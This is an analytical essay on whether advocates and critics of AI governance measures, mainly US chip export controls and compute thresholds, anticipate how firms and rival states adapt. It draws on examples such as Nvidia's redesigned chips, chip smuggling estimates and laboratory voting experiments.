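Three weeks before the first chip controls, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that America's competitors were using "increasingly sophisticated means" to acquire sensitive technology illicitly, and that "we must adapt accordingly" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained the controls that October in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. He wrote that the United States believed China was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, hack American companies and create networks of shell companies to escape the controls.

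In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Shell companies kept buying them, and one of the centres, the National University of Defense Technology, built new supercomputers with the banned chips. Allen gives this evasion as one reason the 2022 rule covers every buyer in China instead of a list of military ones. Export Compliance Daily (2022) quoted his warning that Chinese organisations could change shell companies "in a matter of days or weeks".

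To keep Chinese firms from easily making replacements for the chips, the government also restricted design software, manufacturing equipment and the components for that equipment. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that only American companies made the newly restricted tools. He conceded that ASML of the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron of Japan could develop them over time, but he expected an agreement with the allies before that happened.

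Supporters paid much less attention to what Nvidia might do. Allen presented the link-speed condition as a way to keep chips for video game consoles on sale, and Nvidia used the same condition to sell the A800. On 27 October 2022, a journalist asked Estevez what he would change if he could write the rule again. He named only the restrictions on Americans who help Chinese chip makers, which had surprised many people. Reports of the A800 appeared the following month.

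They also underestimated what Chinese firms could do with the equipment they already had. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later review by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, describes a pattern of underestimating China's ability to work around technical limits. The 2022 rule restricted equipment for making processors at 16 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a more advanced process). Allen described it as an attempt to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line out of business. Less than a year later, Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. SMIC had made it on older lithography machines by exposing each layer of the chip several times.

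### A forecast of smuggling and a plan to detect it

CNAS made the clearest forecast of evasion. Its *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (June 2023) drew attention to both smuggling and cloud rental. Its *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023) estimated that hundreds of chips, or plausibly the low thousands, were smuggled in 2023. It forecast larger operations later because AI would become more important to the Chinese state, the number of controlled chips in the world would grow, and the gap between legal and illegal chips would widen as foreign chips improved and the limits stayed fixed. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* also said that smuggling might grow.

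CNAS expected Chinese buyers to get thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried to smuggle on a large scale, though its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI considers that the prediction appears to have come true. That is right about the direction, but CNAS's later central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, more than it had forecast. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand for that year, so the original forecast may not have been far off. But if the central estimate is right, even the people who had studied smuggling most closely underestimated it.

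CNAS also designed a countermeasure on the assumption that smugglers would try to defeat it. The Bureau of Industry and Security would register exported chips and inspect a random sample, so nobody could know in advance which chips to keep in place. Owners would have to present a chip at such short notice that they could not bring it back from China in time. If N chips are missing from a stock of S, the number of inspections needed to find at least one of them with probability p is

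ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of one million, the bureau needs 229 inspections for about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Each inspection has a 1% chance of landing on a missing chip, so the chance that 229 inspections find none is about 10%. For the same confidence in every six-month period, the bureau would need about 460 inspections a year.

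### What supporters of compute thresholds expected

Heim chose compute partly because he expected firms to adapt. He argued that a developer can raise or lower its model's benchmark score without changing the model much, but that developers are already under strong pressure to use compute efficiently and have little to spare. He also considered whether a developer could split a training run among cloud providers so that each saw an amount below the threshold. For a run ten times the threshold, the developer would need more than ten providers with enough capacity and would have to avoid detection by all of them.

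Heim was less worried about improvements after the main training run. He recommended counting only pre-training compute, because developers fine-tune models so often that counting every round would be burdensome. He also recommended setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin. He did not expect post-training to make up for several generations of growth in compute. That may still be right, but if new reasoning methods allow a tenfold cut in pre-training compute, as Epoch roughly estimated, they make up for about one generation. Under his proposal, a developer could use these methods to replace a pre-training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with one of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the extra post-training would not count.

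Heim proposed compute thresholds as a first filter and was sceptical of any AI law without a way to update it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents the same view, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a shorter argument for thresholds that came closer to treating companies as passive. Written before GPT-5, it noted that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute and that leading companies were still scaling up. It therefore suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people expected GPT-5 to use. This assumed that OpenAI would keep its methods, but OpenAI changed them, and GPT-5 took far less compute than the trend implied.

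The table sorts these examples by how they treat adaptation.

| Source | Kind of source | Response considered | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | Speech | Illicit acquisition | Mentioned |
| CSIS, October 2022 | Policy paper | Shell companies, Chinese substitutes | Built into the controls it explains |
| CNAS, October 2023 | Research paper | Smuggling | Built into the proposed inspections |
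| Heim | Research paper | Splitting a run, better algorithms | Built into the proposed use of thresholds |
| Transformer | Opinion article | None in its central step | Assumes that scaling continues |
| AI Act | Statute | Better algorithms | Built in through the power to amend |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | Changes in technology | Left to yearly advice and a new law |

The research papers discuss adaptation more than the speech or the opinion article does, but they also have more room for qualifications. A speaker who leaves out adaptation may still have thought about it. The examples are also all fairly long, so they can't show how often shorter campaign messages leave out adaptation.

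The final wording of a statute may not show what its sponsors anticipated. Lawmakers removed SB 1047's performance test, the Attorney General's power to update SB 53, and the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models. Someone who read only the final texts might conclude that the sponsors had overlooked better algorithms and distillation, but they had lost these provisions in negotiations, possibly because of lobbying.

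### Responses that nobody can measure yet

Some estimates hold behaviour fixed because no one has data on how regulated parties respond. Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of large models does this, but it is still a useful baseline if people who quote it also mention the assumption.

Leaving a response out of a forecast has the same effect as assuming it will be zero, and zero is rarely the most likely value. A forecaster who cannot estimate a response can often still set limits on it. CNAS had very little data on smuggling in 2023, and its estimate of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips was too wide for a precise forecast, but it showed officials that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

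If researchers omit responses to regulation because they lack data, they should include those responses once data become available. Research on chip controls has followed this pattern. Epoch now models smuggling, and the Institute for Progress compared a ban with and without smuggling. Nobody has documented a developer avoiding a compute threshold, so we can't yet test this explanation on forecasts about thresholds. The explanation is also weaker for responses that people could have predicted without data. For example, officials could have asked what Nvidia would sell if slower links made a chip exempt, even without a record of past redesigns.

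### The voting experiment

People may also neglect responses they have enough information to predict. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) tested this in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, a laboratory study in which participants played a game for money and voted on whether to change its payoffs. "Equilibrium effects" are the changes in everyone's behaviour that follow a new policy.

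The payoffs below are invented but have the structure of such a game. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The policy is a tax of $1 on cooperating and $5 on defecting.

| Choices | Your payoff without the tax | Your payoff with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $10 | $9 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | $12 | $7 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | $2 | $1 |
| Both defect | $4 | −$1 |

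Without the tax, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get $4. With the tax, each earns more by cooperating, so both cooperate and get $9. The tax lowers every payoff in the table, yet it leaves both players better off because it changes what they do. A voter who expects everyone to keep defecting will compare $4 without the tax to −$1 with it, and vote against the tax.

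A majority of participants voted against policies of this kind. Participants also supported the reverse change, which brings a direct benefit but creates a dilemma. In the example, cooperating players who already have the tax would seem to gain $1 each by repealing it, but they would end up with $4 instead of $9 once everyone started to defect. Dal Bó and colleagues found that participants systematically underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behaviour, and that this error affected their votes.

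Overrating a compute threshold would be like voting for the repeal. The threshold looks attractive if developers still train the models they had planned, but less so if some train smaller models or replace training with inference.

The result is harder to apply to the people who design AI policy. The participants faced an unfamiliar game, whereas Allen and the CNAS researchers had studied export controls and wrote about evasion at length. The experiment is more relevant to voters, and perhaps to legislators who must judge many subjects quickly.

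Researchers could test this explanation by asking supporters of a threshold how many models it would cover, then asking how each major developer would respond, and then repeating the first question. If the estimates fell, the supporters had probably neglected the developers' responses. If the estimates stayed the same, the supporters had either already accounted for those responses or expected them to be small.

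### Thinking only one step ahead

A related explanation is that people consider how others will respond but stop too soon. Economists call theories of this kind level-k models, where k is the number of steps a person reasons through. The standard illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22. With unlimited steps, everyone picks 0. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the first-round average was about 37 and many guesses were near 33 or 22, which suggests that most people reasoned only one or two steps.

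Under a compute threshold, a level-0 developer trains whatever it had planned. A level-1 regulator chooses the best rule for that developer, a level-2 developer responds to the rule, and a level-3 regulator plans for the response. In the invented example used earlier, each tenfold increase in compute is worth $100 million and compliance costs $15 million. A level-1 regulator that wants to cover a planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but spare smaller ones sets the threshold at 1.9 × 10²⁵. A level-2 developer then stops at the threshold, because doing so loses it only about $2 million. A level-3 regulator would have chosen 1.4 × 10²⁵. Stopping there would cost the developer about $15.5 million, so it would comply, although developers with slightly smaller plans would now have a reason to cut them.

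The history of the chip controls partly fits this account. When the Commerce Department closed the gap that had allowed the A800, it did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia made use of this in the H20. Harithas and Schumacher describe similar gaps in the controls on equipment. The United States restricted SMIC's advanced factories more tightly than its older ones, but an automated overhead track carried silicon wafers between an advanced factory and an older one, so the two worked as a single plant. In 2024 the department told exporters to treat such a physical connection as a warning sign. Whether or not SMIC built the track because of the controls, officials had set different rules for the two kinds of factory without preventing a company from connecting them.

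The same officials had planned several steps ahead against China, however, since they restricted the tools for making replacement chips before China had them. Any shallow reasoning was mainly about Nvidia, which they may have seen as a company that would obey rather than as an opponent like China.

Another possible explanation is that officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security foresaw the A800 but wrongly believed that its slower links would make it a poor chip for training large models. CSIS found that the bureau had put too much weight on link speed as a bottleneck. Better analysis of Nvidia's incentives would not have prevented such an error about technology. Internal papers from before October 2022 could settle the question by showing whether officials discussed a chip with slower links and predicted that it would be of little use.

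### What campaigners gain from a simple claim

Politicians and campaigners may understand adaptation but leave it out of their arguments because a simple claim wins more support. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) provides indirect evidence. In its experiment, participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would make them better off. Only 27.5% supported a reform that worked through a tax. Support was 70% for a "priority" policy, whose incentives would make it attractive even to people who wrongly expected others not to change their behaviour. Adding such incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7%. Most of the difference came from participants with mistaken beliefs about how others would respond.

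Ghidoni and colleagues studied this bias as a way to win support for good policies, but a campaigner could also use it to promote a measure that would work well only if nobody adapted.

Even a careful author may give a slogan more prominence than its qualifications. Allen wrote that the controls were "strangling with an intent to kill", a phrase that is easy to remember and suggests China could do little in response. Further on, he wrote that China had been hoarding manufacturing equipment and that the full consequences were not yet clear. A reader who knew only the slogan would think China much more passive than Allen did.

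But campaigners don't always gain by ignoring adaptation. Once a measure exists, evidence of adaptation becomes an argument for a stronger one. Gottheimer, for example, used the renting of chips to promote his cloud bill. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that precedent should have led people to expect smuggling, and uses its likely scale to argue for more enforcement. If advocates leave out adaptation because doing so helps their campaigns, the omission should appear mostly in proposals for new measures, and much less in proposals to tighten existing ones.

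A better test would compare what the same organisation tells different audiences. If its technical papers discuss evasion but its advertisements never do, it has probably simplified on purpose. A randomised trial could then test whether leaving out evasion helps win support, by adding a sentence about likely evasion to half of the advertisements and measuring whether support is lower among the people who see it.

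### Planning to amend the rule

Someone who expects to revise a rule may reasonably start with a simple version. Less than three weeks after the first chip controls, Estevez said "We're not done" and "as technology moves, we're going to stay with it". He said this before the A800 became public, so it was not an excuse for the gap. Raimondo's warning against redesigned chips is weaker evidence about the original plan, because she gave it after Nvidia had redesigned its chips.

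A simple rule also helps while officials are learning, because they can issue it sooner, firms can understand it, and firms' responses show where it is weak. In 2022 Washington would have had to guess which property of a chip Nvidia would reduce, but a year later it knew from Nvidia's response.

This explanation works only if the government can amend the rule before adaptation does lasting damage. The A800s that Chinese companies bought before the 2023 rule stayed in China. CNAS calculated in 2023 that the bureau's core budget for administering and enforcing export controls had risen only about 2.5% since 2020 after inflation, although the bureau had many more rules to enforce. Estevez said he could always use more resources. A government that had planned from the start to respond quickly would probably have paid for the staff to do it, though Congress sets the budget and may not have shared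 the plan.

Plans dated before the regulated party first responded would be good evidence that advocates simplified deliberately. Such plans might include a schedule for reviews, a list of expected workarounds or a draft of the next version. The AI Act gives the Commission power to amend the threshold, which shows that lawmakers expected it to need changes, though the Commission has not yet changed it.

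### The opposite error

Opponents of a lever can similarly treat the government as passive. They predict how a firm will escape the rule but don't consider how officials will then respond. In the level-k example, they account for the level-2 developer but ignore the level-3 regulator. They may also assume that a response that cancels some of a rule's effect cancels all of it.

The economist Albert Hirschman found that opponents of reform often make such predictions. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he traced three of their arguments through two centuries of debate over civil rights, the vote and the welfare state. The **perversity** thesis is that a reform worsens the problem it was meant to solve. The **futility** thesis is that it changes nothing important, and the **jeopardy** thesis is that it endangers something valuable that society already has. Because opponents used these arguments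 against very different reforms, Hirschman suspected that much of their appeal came from their form. He did not claim that they were always wrong. A minimum wage can reduce employment, for example, but anyone who claims that a particular one does needs to show it with evidence.

All three arguments appear in debates about AI. Steinfeld (2025) makes a perversity claim when he calls American measures against Chinese chip development "actively counterproductive" to the government's own goals, and a jeopardy claim when he warns that they risk devastating the American chip industry. He sets aside whether the goals are right, which makes the perversity claim easier to test because it can be judged against the government's stated goals.

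Critics of compute thresholds commonly make the futility argument. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether they "will achieve anything", and Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the claim in its title. But someone who calls a threshold ineffective may mean that developers will escape it, or that compute is a poor guide to danger. Hooker's essay is largely about how compute relates to risk, so evidence that no developer avoids the threshold would not answer her objection.

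Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer that such laws could affect. That is a reason to check her argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false. Supporters of these laws have interests too, since research institutes need funding and influence, and officials want to defend their own rules.

The futility and perversity arguments also tend to undermine each other, as Hirschman noticed. If smugglers and cloud providers gave Chinese companies all the American chips they wanted, the controls would be futile, but they would also bring Huawei few customers. The controls could push many customers to Huawei only by making American chips harder to get. An opponent of the controls can consistently claim some of both effects, but then has to say how much of each, since more of one leaves less room for the other.

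### Telling a sound prediction from a rhetorical one

A sound prediction of adaptation includes who will respond, how, and by roughly how much, so that others can check it later. The critics of the chip controls whom Allen set out to answer in 2022 gave most of these details. They made an early version of the argument that controls speed up Chinese chip making, predicting that Chinese chip designers would gain the customers and revenue that Nvidia lost.

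So far Huawei has gained customers but has not caught up with Nvidia. The critics did not say when it would, so they could still turn out to be right, but a forecast with no deadline is hard to count as a success.

Allen accepted the critics' reasoning but not their conclusion. If controls on chips alone would help Chinese chip makers, he argued, the United States should also restrict the equipment they needed. A prediction that firms will adapt to a control can therefore support either dropping that control or adding another. To choose between them, we need to know the downsides of the added control and how firms would respond to it.

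"Firms will find a way around it" is true of almost any law, including those that work. Someone predicting evasion should explain why a particular measure is more vulnerable than others, as Pistillo and Villalobos did when they estimated how much training compute each technique could save. They should also compare the expected result with what would have happened without the measure.

These standards apply to supporters too. A supporter who calls a loophole small should estimate its size, and one who says officials will close it should say when. Collecting dated predictions from both sides and scoring them later would help, including predictions about measures that firms barely resisted. Hirschman gathered arguments against reforms, and Kane described controls that failed, but neither counted how often such predictions came true.

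An opponent's reaction to a proposed repair can also show whether their stated objection is the real one. Someone who objects to a threshold because developers can avoid it by distilling models has a reason to support counting distilled models, or at least to explain why that repair would fail or cost too much. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* criticises fixed thresholds but also suggests improvements, including thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) criticised the United States for imposing the chip controls alone, and officials could respond by bringing in allies. The Netherlands and Japan later agreed to join. An opponent who rejects every such repair without giving a reason probably has some other objection to the measure.
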